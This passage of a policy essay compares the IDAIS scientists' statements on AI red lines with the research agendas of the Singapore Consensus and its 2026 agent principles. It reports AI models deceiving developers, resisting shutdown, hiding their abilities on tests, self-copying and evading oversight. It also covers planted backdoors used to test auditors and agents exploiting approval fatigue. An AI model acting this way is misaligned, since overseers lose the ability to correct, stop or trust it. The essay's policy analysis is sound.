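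For example, tests might show that a model can rent a server and move files to it but can't yet start a working copy of itself. The model wouldn't have crossed the red line on self-copying, but regulators might well set the early-warning threshold at about this point. The developer would then have to explain in its safety case why the model won't manage the remaining step, independent auditors would check the argument, and the state could require experts to approve the safety case before any further training or release. After release, automated checks would monitor whether the safety case's assumptions still held, and would shut the model down safely if someone ran it in conditions the case did not cover.

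This works considerably better as regulation than the Beijing statement, because a developer and a regulator would both know what to do before a line is crossed. But it depends on safety cases that nobody could write at the time. The signatories acknowledged that researchers had not yet developed the science needed to control such systems.

The remaining proposal is for states, philanthropists and companies to support research on verification through a series of Global AI Safety and Verification Funds. Researchers would look for ways to check a developer's claims about a model without exposing the developer's secrets. States might later use the same methods to check each other's claims, for example through audits, software logs or mechanisms built into AI chips. The signatories noted that trusted verification methods had made earlier international agreements possible despite political tension.

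The amount of money they asked for seems to have changed during drafting. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good* (Gardels, 2024) printed a version in which the funds would eventually reach a third of AI research and development. In the version IDAIS published, they should grow to "a significant fraction" of it. Gardels co-founded the Berggruen Institute and edits its magazine, so he was close to the event, and the most likely explanation is that he was working from an earlier draft. If so, someone removed the text's hardest demand, and the only number left from Ditchley Park and Beijing, even though no government was chairing.

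Gardels compared the series to Pugwash, which he credits with influencing several arms-control treaties, and wrote that only "disinterested scientists" had a chance of counterbalancing companies and national security establishments. That description fits Hinton or Bengio better than it fits signatories such as Zhipu AI's chief scientist and Anthropic's Bowman. The signatures of these company scientists are arguably more significant because they were supporting audits that their own employers would have to undergo.

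### Shanghai: from what systems can do to what they do

The dialogue returned to China on 22–25 July 2025, just before the World AI Conference, China's main AI event. The Safe AI Forum's partners in Shanghai were the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute, whose dean is Yao. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories, including Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to Elon Musk's company xAI, and a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. Four signatories work for the Safe AI Forum or for FAR.AI, its former parent, so the organisers persuaded slightly fewer outsiders than the total suggests.

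The subject was deception, the last of the five Beijing red lines. Earlier statements had treated loss of control mostly as a future danger, but here the signatories wrote that some existing systems "already demonstrate the capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety and control efforts, and gave examples.

The participants made three requests, according to IDAIS. Developers should have to evaluate advanced models before release and monitor them afterwards. The international community should agree on "Global Verifiable Red Lines" for actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. The third request, the only one that was largely a new emphasis, was for researchers to work on systems that are safe by design, so that safety doesn't have to be added at the end.

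Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the new red lines as behavioural. Three of the five Beijing lines forbid a system from being able to do something, whereas a behavioural line forbids only doing it, so a developer could sell a model that can copy itself as long as it never does. Such lines are much easier for developers to accept, and by 2025 a ban on abilities would have covered more and more existing models. But behavioural lines are harder to verify. An examiner can test for an ability before release, while checking behaviour requires monitoring for as long as the model is in use, and the signatories had just warned that some models behave deceptively.

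Neither IDAIS's summary nor Concordia AI's mentions the earlier demands for registration, conditional market access or a third of research budgets. These had been among the most concrete demands in the series, though the summaries are short and may have omitted them for brevity.

After the discussions, the scientists again presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and company executives. This time the organisers didn't report enthusiasm or any other reaction. Hinton also met separately with Chen Jining, Shanghai's Party Secretary and a member of the Politburo, and with a vice minister of science and technology. The official summaries of both meetings contain general remarks about balancing development with safety. Concordia AI thinks Hinton probably raised the specific dangers he talks about in public, but the summaries don't mention them.

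Concordia AI also believed this was Hinton's first visit to China. If so, he either joined the 2024 Beijing dialogue remotely or only signed its statement, although the organisers' account reads as if he attended in person.

### London: thresholds in place of red lines

The fifth meeting took place at the Royal Society in London from 17 to 19 April 2026, with the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative as co-host. Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), a news item on preventing large-scale harm from AI-driven attacks, reproduces the statement in Chinese and English. The statement does not contain the phrase "red line".

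The subject was the misuse of AI by criminals, terrorists and individuals to carry out cyberattacks or make dangerous pathogens. The signatories predicted that, within a year, non-state actors with minimal capacity would gain some cyberattack capabilities that had belonged to states. They thought some damage was now likely because governments had prepared too slowly, but that urgent action could still prevent society-wide damage. They thought biological misuse was following more slowly.

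The signatories' requests were more practical than before. They asked governments and developers to jointly set cyber capability thresholds that would trigger testing before release and, where necessary, a delay. The delay would give defenders early access to the model to fix the weaknesses it finds. The signatories thought this mattered especially for models with public weights, because nobody can recall the weights after release. They wanted a "legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone". On biology, they asked for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar material. They also asked for graded oversight modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with authorities getting early access to the riskiest models.

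The change from red lines to thresholds makes sense because defenders need a model that finds weaknesses in software as much as attackers do, and a ban on the ability would deprive both of it. A less comfortable reason may be that, on a strict reading, some systems had already reached or crossed the Beijing red line on cyberattacks. The signatories wrote that some frontier systems could already execute offensive operations that used to take specialists weeks. The scientists could have declared a breach and demanded action, but they proposed ways of managing the systems instead.

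The London meeting had no government host, yet many of the people who had met in Beijing two years earlier produced a text there without a single red line. They still asked for binding law, which the Singapore text does not, and the four founders still saw loss of control as a danger ahead. Although a government host may keep prohibitions out of a text, some of the pressure towards softer forms evidently comes from the subject and the progress of the technology, and would affect scientists under any host.

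### How independent the series is

No government convened these meetings, but several participants have close government ties. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) examines the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions that launched in February 2025 and presents itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes. Singer and colleagues highlight three of the association's leading figures, Fu Ying, Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, the last of whom they describe as an important external adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. All three have signed IDAIS statements. The Beijing Academy, which co-hosted the 2024 dialogue, also belongs to the association.

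Its main purpose, according to Singer and colleagues, is to represent China in international conversations about AI. Its exact relationship to the government was unclear when they wrote in June 2025. A month later, an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, said publicly that several institutions had founded it with the government's support. So some of the Chinese participants who spoke for themselves at the Shanghai dialogue were also leading a body meant to represent China elsewhere. Two other signatories in Shanghai worked for the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state-affiliated think tank.

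Singer and colleagues have some ties to the series. Oliver Guest wrote the 2023 guide to AI safety dialogues with Fynn Heide of the Safe AI Forum, and the president of the Carnegie Endowment, which published the paper, signed the Venice statement. They still acknowledge the limits of what the association has achieved, and they think Beijing supported it mainly to gain a part in global discussions.

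Participants from other countries also included officials. Karine Perset, who signed at Ditchley Park, works on AI at the OECD. Ong Chen Hui, an assistant chief executive of Singapore's IMDA, signed the Venice statement seven months before her agency organised the Singapore meeting. Kwok-Yan Lam, who runs Singapore's AI Safety Institute, signed in both Beijing and Venice. Under the usual definitions, a dialogue that includes serving officials is closer to track 1.5 than to track 2, whatever its organisers call it. Officials from Singapore had also been willing, as individuals, to endorse red lines before their country hosted its own meeting.

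A better test of independence is whether the statements include proposals that the governments concerned would rather avoid. To some extent they do. Registration and outside audits would bind Chinese developers as much as American ones, and the London proposal to delay some open-weight releases would burden Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, whose best-known model has public weights. But none of the five Beijing red lines concerns mass surveillance or conventional weapons, two government uses of AI. The organisers set out to discuss extreme risks, which might fully explain the omission. A list containing surveillance would also have been much harder to present to senior Chinese officials on the second day.

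These ties are an advantage for people who want the statements to have an effect. Singer and colleagues point out that Chinese academics are among the main channels through which policy ideas reach the country's leaders. A statement signed by Xue Lan may therefore be more likely to reach them than one signed only by professors without such access. Contacts also continue between meetings. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) mentions that Heide led a delegation to Yao's college at Tsinghua in March 2026, a month before the London meeting.

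### Official weight

The statements have no mandate, since no government asked for them. The participants attend in a personal capacity, subject to the qualifications just described. No account by the organisers or Concordia AI mentions a government endorsing the red lines. Officials in China gave the participants a hearing twice, and there is one report of official enthusiasm.

Follow-through takes longer to judge. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, Ya-Qin Zhang claimed influence on governments but gave no example. The closest candidates come from China, but none is an adequate example of such influence.

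Some of the safety proposals in the Global AI Governance Action Plan, which the World AI Conference released in July 2025, resemble those from Venice. According to Concordia AI, the plan includes risk testing, emergency response and information sharing about threats. But many people outside the dialogues had proposed the same measures, and Concordia AI's list of the plan's safety provisions includes no red lines. The plan appeared in the conference's name, not the central government's, and no body was responsible for carrying it out.

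CAICT released a new version of its voluntary safety commitments for Chinese companies at the same conference, days after two of its staff had signed the Shanghai statement. Twenty-two companies had signed up, promising among other things to have safety teams, test models and take part in international dialogue. According to Concordia AI, none of these promises is a prohibition, and the commitments don't define which frontier risks they cover. This suggests that individuals will agree to more than their institutions will adopt.

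The most distinctive trace of the dialogues is in a framework for managing severe AI risks that the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published that month. Like the Venice statement, it combines red lines with early-warning indicators. It covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception, all of which also appear in the Beijing lines. The laboratory then tested 18 models against it. The dialogues seem to have influenced the framework, although the laboratory's director had proposed a similar system of yellow and red lines in July 2024, before Venice. But the framework is guidance for developers and has no legal force. The scientists had also mostly persuaded people who were already taking part, since the laboratory co-hosted the Shanghai dialogue and Concordia AI's chief executive signed the statement there.

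Singer and colleagues think a 2025 speech by Xi Jinping suggests that the people behind the association may be influencing the leadership's thinking and laying a foundation for regulation. If so, the dialogues could claim some credit, since several of the same people took part in them, though credit for a change in outlook is easy to claim and impossible to measure. By June 2025 the association had not yet led to substantial domestic safety policy, such as rigorous testing of Chinese frontier models.

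Governments outside China came closest to the idea of red lines at the Seoul summit, two months after the Beijing dialogue. Concordia AI reports that its chief executive, Brian Tse, told the summit there was an urgent need to build agreement on international red lines. The ministers committed to identifying risk thresholds. Thresholds had other supporters, including companies that already used them, so the commitment can't be counted as a success for the scientists or as a deliberate rejection of their proposal.

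### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

On 22 September 2025 a larger group took the demand to the United Nations, where Maria Ressa, a Nobel Peace Prize laureate, announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the General Assembly's high-level week. The first signatories were 200 politicians and scientists, ten of them Nobel laureates, according to Wikipedia's *Global call for AI red lines*. Bengio, Russell and several other participants in the dialogues supported the call, as did campaigners such as the head of PauseAI US, who would be unlikely to be invited to a closed meeting with Chinese officials.

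The campaign asked governments to reach an international agreement on clear and verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. None of the Ditchley Park, Beijing or Venice statements had set governments a deadline. Because the campaign set one, anyone can see on 1 January 2027 whether governments have done what the signatories asked.

The call specifies a date but leaves the choice of red lines to governments. It offers suggestions, among them bans on designing biological weapons, on mass surveillance and on AI systems that impersonate people. The two dozen people in Beijing had agreed on specific lines, but two hundred people from many fields and countries would have struggled to do the same. The suggested ban on mass surveillance shows how different their list might have been from the one in Beijing.

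## The same risks in the Singapore and Beijing texts

Five of the eight academics who planned the first Singapore Consensus had already signed the list of red lines in the Beijing IDAIS statement of March 2024. The Singapore text, whose writing Tegmark, Mindermann and colleagues (2025) coordinated, is about thirty pages long. It covers almost the same dangers as the Beijing list but prohibits none of them. The table sets each red line beside the matching passages of the Singapore text.

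| | Beijing, 2024 | Singapore, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Self-copying and self-improvement | No system "should be able to copy or improve itself" without explicit human approval and assistance. | Test how good systems are at AI research. Study whether systems that improve themselves keep their goals. Nothing on self-copying. |
| Power-seeking | No system should take actions to "unduly increase its power and influence". | Find valid ways to measure "power-seeking tendencies". Assess whether systems can earn or seize money and computing resources on their own. |
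| Weapons | No system should substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions. | Measure how much a system helps people plan attacks. Test for dangerous chemical, biological and nuclear knowledge, and find ways to remove it. |
| Cyberattacks | No system should be able to carry out, on its own, cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm. | Test for offensive cyber ability. If a system can substantially help malicious users attack, "this may be considered an unacceptable risk". |
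| Deception | No system should be able to consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines. | Find methods that reveal suppressed abilities. Check whether a model's written reasoning reflects how it reached its answer. |
| Is anything forbidden? | Yes, in all five cases. | No. |
| Who must act? | Developers must show that their systems will not cross the lines. Governments must register models and enforce common standards. | Nobody has a duty. Researchers, funders and developers may take up the work. |

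The 2025 Singapore text covers every subject in the Beijing text except self-copying. The research priority on replication quoted in the first section comes from the 2026 update. The 2025 text does list abilities that could help a system escape control, such as evading oversight, acquiring money and computing power, and hacking. A system would need several of these to copy itself to a rented server, so the contributors may have thought the list covered self-copying. The Beijing signatories wanted no system to improve itself without human approval and help. The Singapore contributors ask whether a system that repeatedly improves itself will keep its original goals, which matters only if somebody lets such a system run.

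Applying the Beijing line on weapons requires comparing people with and without a model, which the Singapore Consensus calls an uplift study. Some AI companies had already run such studies on planning biological attacks. The Singapore Consensus also explains that a limit would be hard to apply because some laboratory protocols serve both harmless and harmful experiments, and a user can split a harmful task into steps that each look innocent. A company that refuses only requests that are dangerous in themselves would answer every step. It would still breach the Beijing line, which counts the total help a system gives, but it might never find out.

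The sentence on cyberattacks is the closest the Singapore text comes to a red line. Unlike the Beijing version, it also covers attacks that people direct themselves. But "may be considered" is weak wording, and the contributors don't specify who would make that judgment or what would follow from it.

The two texts define deception differently. The Singapore Consensus defines dishonesty as stating something that the model assesses to be false. It acknowledges that researchers often cannot tell what a model assesses to be true, and that honesty then has no workable definition. The Beijing statement avoids this difficulty by defining deception through its effect on people: the system consistently causes its designers or regulators to misunderstand it. An examiner could apply that test without knowing what the model believes, or whether it has beliefs at all.

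The examiner would still need a way to catch a model that misleads people, and the Singapore text has a useful proposal. Researchers build a model with a hidden flaw, such as harmful behavior that appears only after a particular trigger, and then check whether the usual safety tests find it. The contributors compare this to giving mice a disease to test treatments. If auditors regularly miss planted flaws, nobody should trust their reports that a commercial model has no hidden flaws.

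### "Red line", "threshold" and "unacceptable"

The 2025 text uses the phrase "red lines" once, in a list of future work on testing that includes "developing technical 'red lines' or risk thresholds", automated tests and shared protocols. It treats the two terms as near-equivalents. The Venice signatories had distinguished them, with a threshold serving as an early warning that a model was approaching a red line.

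The Singapore Consensus uses the word "threshold" eight times, never with a number. Most of these passages describe how developers use risk assessments to decide when to act. It also gives "carefully defined risk thresholds" as its first example of an area of mutual interest. The contributors therefore thought that rivals could cooperate on the point at which a developer must act, which is much of what an agreed limit would require.

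This idea is almost absent from IMDA officials' summary of the text. In the Consensus, assessors determine whether risks "cross thresholds that demand specific action". In the officials' essay, *Strengthening global AI Safety*, they determine whether risks "demand specific action", and the essay never uses the word "threshold". The officials may have shortened the sentence or copied it from an earlier draft, so the omission is weak evidence of reluctance. But governments in Southeast Asia, for whom the officials were partly writing, would not have learned from the essay that thresholds were on the agenda.

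The word "unacceptable" occurs four times, once in the sentence on cyberattacks. The other three concern systems that do something their users or developers did not want, which is more an engineering matter than a legal one.

A passage on human oversight goes further than any of these words. It starts from the view that humans "should ultimately remain in control" of general-purpose agents, AI systems that act on their own across many kinds of task. The contributors then cite Ashby's law, a principle from the study of control systems that a controller generally needs to be at least as complex as the thing it controls. People think at a limited speed and lose concentration, so some systems may be impossible for them to control even in principle. If both points are right, it seems to follow that nobody should build such systems, but the contributors conclude only that researchers should work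 out how to measure these limits.

### Names on both lists

The planners who had signed red lines were Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song, Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang. According to IDAIS's list of signatories, all five signed both the Beijing and Venice statements. Max Tegmark signed only the Ditchley Park statement, which called for red lines without specifying any. The remaining planners, Luke Ong and Tegan Maharaj, are not on the list.

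At least nine other contributors to the Singapore text had signed in Beijing or Venice:

- Kwok-Yan Lam, head of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and Ong Chen Hui of IMDA
- Fynn Heide and Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum, and Adam Gleave of FAR.AI
- Robert Trager of Oxford, Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Chaochao Lu of the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Benjamin Prud'homme of the Canadian institute Mila

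That is roughly one in ten of the people outside the planning committee, against more than half of the committee itself.

The overlap shows that the planners knew about the Beijing list and had no objection in principle to prohibitions. It doesn't show that Singapore's government talked them out of including any. A doctor who has signed a petition for a smoking ban might leave that demand out of a paper on lung cancer without any pressure from the journal. It is more surprising that the Singapore Consensus cites about 150 works but neither the Beijing nor the Venice statement, although the Beijing signatories had asked for much of the same research.

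### Did research priorities replace red lines?

The scientists themselves had mostly not given up on prohibitions by April 2025, judging by the planners' calls for them soon afterwards. Russell and Xue Lan were at the Shanghai dialogue three months later, where the scientists called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines". Bengio and Russell supported the Global Call for AI Red Lines that September. Its individual signatories also include Gleave, Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Siméon Campos of the non-profit SaferAI and Brian Tse of Concordia AI, all of whom contributed to the Singapore text.

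The scientists had also written about research before Singapore. The Beijing statement has sections on governance, measurement and evaluation, and technical collaboration. The Singapore text greatly expands the last two and drops governance. The scientists seem to have regarded research and rules as parts of the same programme, and to have written up only the research in Singapore.

A government that reads only the Singapore text will find no rules in it, however, and in that sense the replacement is real. Its request for research funding is also weaker. The Beijing signatories asked for a third of AI research budgets, while the Singapore contributors call for "accelerated investment" without giving an amount.

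### Why the Singapore text has no prohibitions

The best-supported explanation is that the organisers set out to produce a research agenda. SCAI said the meeting was meant to clarify the "research landscape, priorities and gaps". The planners built their consultation draft from the International AI Safety Report and from research agendas by the British AISI, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and others, so the text naturally became a list of research problems.

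The scope doesn't explain the missing budget figure, since a research agenda could easily have included one. It also leaves open who chose that scope. The host announced it on its page, but the planners may have proposed it.

The number of participants probably mattered too. The planners wanted to "synthesise points of broad consensus among diverse researchers", and a proposal that even a few people strongly opposed would have been hard to describe that way. Anyone who disagreed in Beijing could decline to sign, but the Singapore text listed all participants as contributors, so a prohibition would have appeared above the names of people who had argued against it.

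The contributors' disagreement about loss of control would have made this worse, since someone who finds the danger implausible has little reason to accept a ban on self-improvement. But the Beijing line on weapons doesn't depend on loss of control. If that disagreement had been the main obstacle, the Singapore text would probably have kept a ban on helping people design biological weapons, and it didn't. Two hundred people also agreed on the Global Call by asking for red lines and leaving governments to decide what those should be. The Singapore contributors could have done the same.

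Company and government staff might have resisted prohibitions. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft all had employees among the Singapore contributors, whereas no one from a large American developer signed in Beijing. Still, the head of Zhipu AI signed the Beijing list, and Anthropic's Sam Bowman signed in Venice. Officials were not all opposed either. Lam and Ong had signed, and the Singapore contributors included a member of the EU's AI Office, which helps to apply a law that bans some uses of AI. The more likely problem is that a few willing employees can choose to sign red lines, but if participants are listed automatically, their employers might want to review the text beforehand. I have no evidence that any employer did.

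The host's wish for confidence in AI is harder to weigh. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo*, Teo (2026) told the second Singapore meeting that her country viewed safety as part of its "value proposition", not as "a brake on innovation". In *Closing remarks by Minister Josephine Teo*, given at a United Nations panel, she encouraged people not to see scientific input as "a constraint on policy flexibility" and asked for standardised evaluation methods that work "across different regulatory contexts". A red line does constrain policy flexibility, and countries with different laws can share a test more easily than a ban, so a research agenda suited her government well. But a wish for public confidence doesn't by itself rule out prohibitions, which are part of the reason people trust medicines and aircraft.

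The participants' accounts leave the question open. Neither Tegmark nor Xue Lan told Davies that anyone had proposed or rejected red lines in Singapore. Tegmark said that he felt "much more optimistic about the next summit now than after Paris", and he hoped governments would adopt binding safety standards before that summit. He apparently saw the agenda as a step towards regulation. That fits a deliberate strategy of first showing that scientists agree and asking for rules later, though it was one planner's view.

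On this evidence, any influence the host had probably came at the beginning, in what it asked the scientists to write, so nobody would have needed to strike out a prohibition later. The consultation draft and the correspondence between IMDA and the planning committee would show whether that is right. Scientists can also leave out red lines without a government host, as they did at the London dialogue.

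### Measuring before drawing the line

Supporters of the Singapore approach can argue that enforceable limits have to wait for better ways to measure safety. The Singapore contributors, several of whom had signed the Beijing statement, judged that neither tests nor mathematical guarantees could yet provide the proof of safety that the statement demands of developers. A regulator enforcing that demand in 2025 would have had to halt the most advanced models or accept evidence it knew was inadequate.

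The contributors say the tests fall short because a model may score well by being good at taking tests, its results may not carry over to real use, and a test meant to measure something as abstract as power-seeking may be measuring something else. A regulator using such a test would punish some harmless systems and miss some dangerous ones, and companies would have good grounds to challenge its decisions. Even the Venice signatories, who wanted binding rules, wrote that they needed to build "further scientific consensus on risks and red lines", according to IDAIS.

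However, a research agenda can postpone the line indefinitely. The Beijing signatories wanted the methods ready before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing a line. The Singapore contributors set no such deadline and don't specify how accurate a test must be before a government can rely on it. Since developers keep releasing more capable models, there will always be a new one that existing tests don't measure well. The contributors recognise the general problem, which they call the "evidence dilemma". Early action may prove unnecessary, but waiting for clear evidence can leave society unprepared or make action impossible.

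Their own discussion of measurement also answers the claim that lines must wait until measurement improves. They write that better measurement would reduce the need for large safety margins, which implies that a regulator can use a large margin while measurement is poor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model becomes dangerous at a score of 50 on a test of attack skills, and the test can be wrong by 20 points in either direction. The regulator can require safeguards from a score of 30. If researchers cut the error to 5 points, the regulator can raise that threshold to 45. But the wider margin burdens some harmless models.

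The method fails when nobody knows how large the error is. A model that deliberately hides its abilities could score 10 when its true level is far above 50, and no reasonable margin would cover that gap. So the case for doing the research first is strong for deception and power-seeking. It is much weaker for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where companies were already running uplift studies or testing for dangerous abilities. In those areas, a group of scientists could at least have proposed a provisional threshold in 2025. A year later, Bengio and colleagues still listed "practical thresholds for unacceptable levels of risk" in biology and chemistry as a research priority.

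## The 2026 Singapore meeting and what changed

The second Singapore meeting took place on 18 and 19 May 2026 at a hotel on the island of Sentosa. IMDA's *International Scientific Exchange 2026* (2026) gives the dates as 17 to 19 May, perhaps counting a day of side events. More than 100 people from 13 countries attended. The resulting text appeared in July. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) updated the previous year's research agenda and added a companion report on managing the risks of AI agents.

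The meeting is a fair test of one explanation for the missing prohibitions, which is that the other planners shared Tegmark's apparent view of the first agenda as a step towards regulation. If they did, the second edition should have come closer to rules.

| | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 26 April | 18–19 May |
| Countries represented | 11 | 13 |
| Committee | 8 academics | 14 members, including an official and the head of an industry body |
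| Time from meeting to publication | 12 days | At least six weeks |
| Research areas | Risk assessment, development, control | The same three, plus societal resilience |
| Companion document | None | Ten principles for AI agents |
| Uses of "red lines" in the text | 1 | 4 |

### Who ran it

All eight academics who planned the 2025 text stayed on the committee, and six people joined them. Lee Wan Sie of IMDA, who had helped coordinate the writing the year before, became its first government official. Another new member, Chris Meserole, heads the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that several large American AI developers set up to work on safety. The others were Mohan Kankanhalli of the National University of Singapore, Andrew Yao, Brian Tse of Concordia AI and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory.

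It is hard to tell whether these additions made prohibitions more or less likely. Lee's employer wants companies to build AI in Singapore, and the companies behind Meserole's organisation would have to obey any ban. But Yao co-founded the IDAIS dialogues, Tse had signed both the Shanghai statement and the Global Call, and Zhou's laboratory had published a risk framework that includes red lines. Counting Tegmark, who signed at Ditchley Park, at least eight of the fourteen had signed a statement calling for red lines. Even with that majority, the Singapore text contains none, so its scope or the need for everyone to agree probably mattered more than the members' own opinions.

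The first edition of the *Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025) listed five writing coordinators and no secretariat. The 2026 secretariat had seven members: four from IMDA, two from Concordia AI and one from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that Tegmark co-founded. Concordia AI also supplied one of the three lead writers, and the other two came from universities. IMDA still had the most staff on the secretariat, but it now shared the work with two organisations that have their own views on AI risk. This makes it harder to attribute any particular sentence in the text to Singapore's government.

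The drafting process may have changed too. In 2025 the planning committee wrote the consultation draft. In 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, the steering committee and the participants received a draft for comment. This suggests the writers and the secretariat updated the text before most of the committee saw it, though committee members may have advised them earlier.

The 2026 contributors include staff of India's Ministry of Electronics and IT, the Korean, Japanese and British institutes, the EU's AI Office, and CAICT, a Chinese state-affiliated think tank. Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei each have an employee on the list. None of these four companies had anyone on the 2025 list, and neither did India's ministry or CAICT. As in 2025, nobody is listed as working for an American federal agency.

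The 2026 list does not repeat the earlier notice that contributors spoke in their individual capacities. Even without it, the officials were very unlikely to be speaking for their ministries, since a government that wanted to commit itself would hardly do it through one name in a long list.

### What the minister asked for

Teo described four worries when she opened the main conference. People might stop trusting what they see online, and attackers might use AI against banks, hospitals and other essential systems. Jobs might change faster than workers can adapt. Countries might come to depend on AI that they do not control and cannot fully inspect. She also mentioned loss of control, citing studies of agents that try to spread at the expense of everything people care about.

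The Singapore government's influence over AI is greatest over how local banks and hospitals use it. Teo announced a scheme to accredit private companies that test AI systems, so that organisations would know which testers to trust. The companion report suits the government's position because much of its advice is for organisations that deploy agents made by others.

Teo told developers that they were "no longer creating ordinary consumer products" and asked them to be open about what their systems can do, where they fail and what safeguards they have. She asked researchers to make AI easier to test and monitor. She also rejected the assumption that markets alone would solve every problem, but she mentioned no prohibitions or penalties.

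Teo was "encouraged by offers of funding" for the research that the Consensus prioritises, and hoped that the projects would lead "from dialogue to action". Funding would be a much firmer sign of follow-through than the ministers' polite acknowledgement of the first edition, but she named neither the donors nor the amounts. She also said that the UN Development Programme was working with IMDA and the Singapore AI Safety Hub to connect the meeting with the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance.

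### A fourth area of research

The 2025 text covered societal resilience in about a page at the end of its chapter on control. Resilience means preparing society for failures and misuse that were not prevented. In 2026 the contributors made it a separate area because harm had grown despite existing safeguards. Attackers had used one of Anthropic's models for a largely automated series of cyberattacks in 2025, and newer models had since raised the number of real vulnerabilities found in some critical software by more than 1,000 per cent.

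Models with public weights are the strongest argument for resilience. Bengio and colleagues estimate that these models trail the best closed ones by 3 to 12 months, depending on the ability. On that estimate, if a closed model became able in April to find dangerous flaws in hospital software, anyone could download a model with the same skill at some point between July and the following April. The developer of the closed model can cut off suspicious users, but nobody can cut off the users of a downloaded one, so defenders have only those months to repair the software. The contributors want research on tools that help defenders more than attackers, faster repairs, screening orders for synthetic DNA, and shared reporting of serious incidents.

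They haven't given up on prevention. In one experiment they cite, O'Brien and colleagues removed texts about biological hazards from a model's training data. The model was then more than ten times as resistant to relearning the material as models fixed after training. But researchers do not yet know which abilities this works for, or how to do it reliably on a large scale.

Resilience means preparing for safeguards to fail, and the contributors write that people should expect advanced AI to cause "some incidents and systemic harm" even with safeguards in place. Governments can pursue resilience and still set red lines, just as a city can ban arson and fund a fire brigade. An advantage for small countries is that they can build resilience without a foreign company's consent. The risk is that governments will fund it because they have stopped trying to agree on limits.

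### Priorities sorted for officials

A new note at the front of the text sorts the research priorities into seven policy areas:

- cyber misuse
- biological and chemical security
- child safety and image-based abuse
- mental health and consumer protection
- AI agents in the economy
- models with public weights
- loss of control, including AI companies' use of AI to oversee their own development work

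This partly fixes the first edition's lack of ranking. The contributors say they chose the most urgent research in each area, and each item cites the relevant section of the text. A health ministry official can now find the half-dozen problems that concern her, such as testing whether a chatbot reinforces a user's harmful beliefs. But the note doesn't rank the seven areas against each other, and the contributors acknowledge that they did not all agree on priorities. A finance ministry with money for two programmes would still have to choose between areas such as biology and cyberattacks without guidance from the note.

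On child safety, the note describes the science as "comparatively mature" and says the main obstacles are standardisation, adoption, and safeguards that people can easily remove. It reports that the number of realistic AI-made videos appearing to show child sexual abuse rose by more than 26,000 per cent between 2024 and 2025. An increase that large implies a small starting number, but it's still alarming. Scientists could probably have agreed on a prohibition more easily here than in any other area, since almost nobody defends the material and many of the tools for blocking it exist. The note recommends shared data filters, better detection and more measurement.

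### Ten principles for managing agents

The companion report comes closer than the rest of the second edition to telling people how to behave. Its ten principles cover an agent's design (least privilege, traceable identity and auditability), its testing and release (validated deployment, adversarial resilience and multi-agent stability), and its operation (runtime assurance, interruptibility, legibility and human oversight). The report defines each principle and divides the work, mostly among developers, deployers and cloud platforms. It then cites government documents and company practice to show that different organisations have arrived at similar answers.

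Least privilege means that an agent has only the permissions its current task requires. For example, a company's agent for processing travel claims needs to read receipts and fill in a claims form, but not to change employees' bank details or create accounts for other agents. The developer builds in a check before each use of a tool, and the company decides in advance which requests for further access need fresh approval. An inspector could compare the agent's permissions with its task to see whether the company had followed the principle.

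This also helps with a weakness in the Beijing red line on power-seeking, which forbids an undue increase in power without defining "undue". Under least privilege, an agent's access is undue if it goes beyond what the task requires. This test works well for travel claims but badly for an agent told to grow a business, because almost any extra access might help with that.

Chinese and Singaporean guidance already treats least privilege as close to mandatory. China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology told organisations using OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, not to run it with administrator privileges. Singapore's IMDA tells developers in its framework to limit the tools available to each agent. The contributors call least privilege a baseline requirement but acknowledge that it is "not yet an enforceable regulation".

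Interruptibility means that people can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions at any point, and that the agent cannot tamper with the means of doing so. If the agent in the example starts paying every claim twice, stopping it isn't enough, because the money is already gone. The contributors assign responsibility for undoing the damage to whoever controls the environment in which the agent runs. They also want the stop mechanism to be out of the agent's reach, since an agent trying to finish its task might otherwise disable it. Their chapter on risk assessment cites experiments in which some advanced models resisted shutdown when they had not finished their tasks.

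With very little rewriting, this principle could become a red line that no agent should be able to prevent its operator from stopping it. A tester could check this by giving the agent a long task and pressing stop halfway through. Unlike a rule, the companion report does not require anyone to run this test or set consequences for a developer whose agent fails it. Organisations using agents also decide for themselves when a problem is serious enough to intervene.

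The principle of human oversight raises a difficulty for any rule that relies on human approval, such as the Beijing line on self-copying. People who receive many requests for approval begin to accept them without reading, a weakness that both Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified. The contributors recommend asking for approval mainly before risky or irreversible actions, and less often once an agent has proved reliable. This is sensible for travel claims but could be dangerous for self-copying, because an agent might build a long record of good behaviour before it asks to copy itself.

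### How far to trust the agreement on agents

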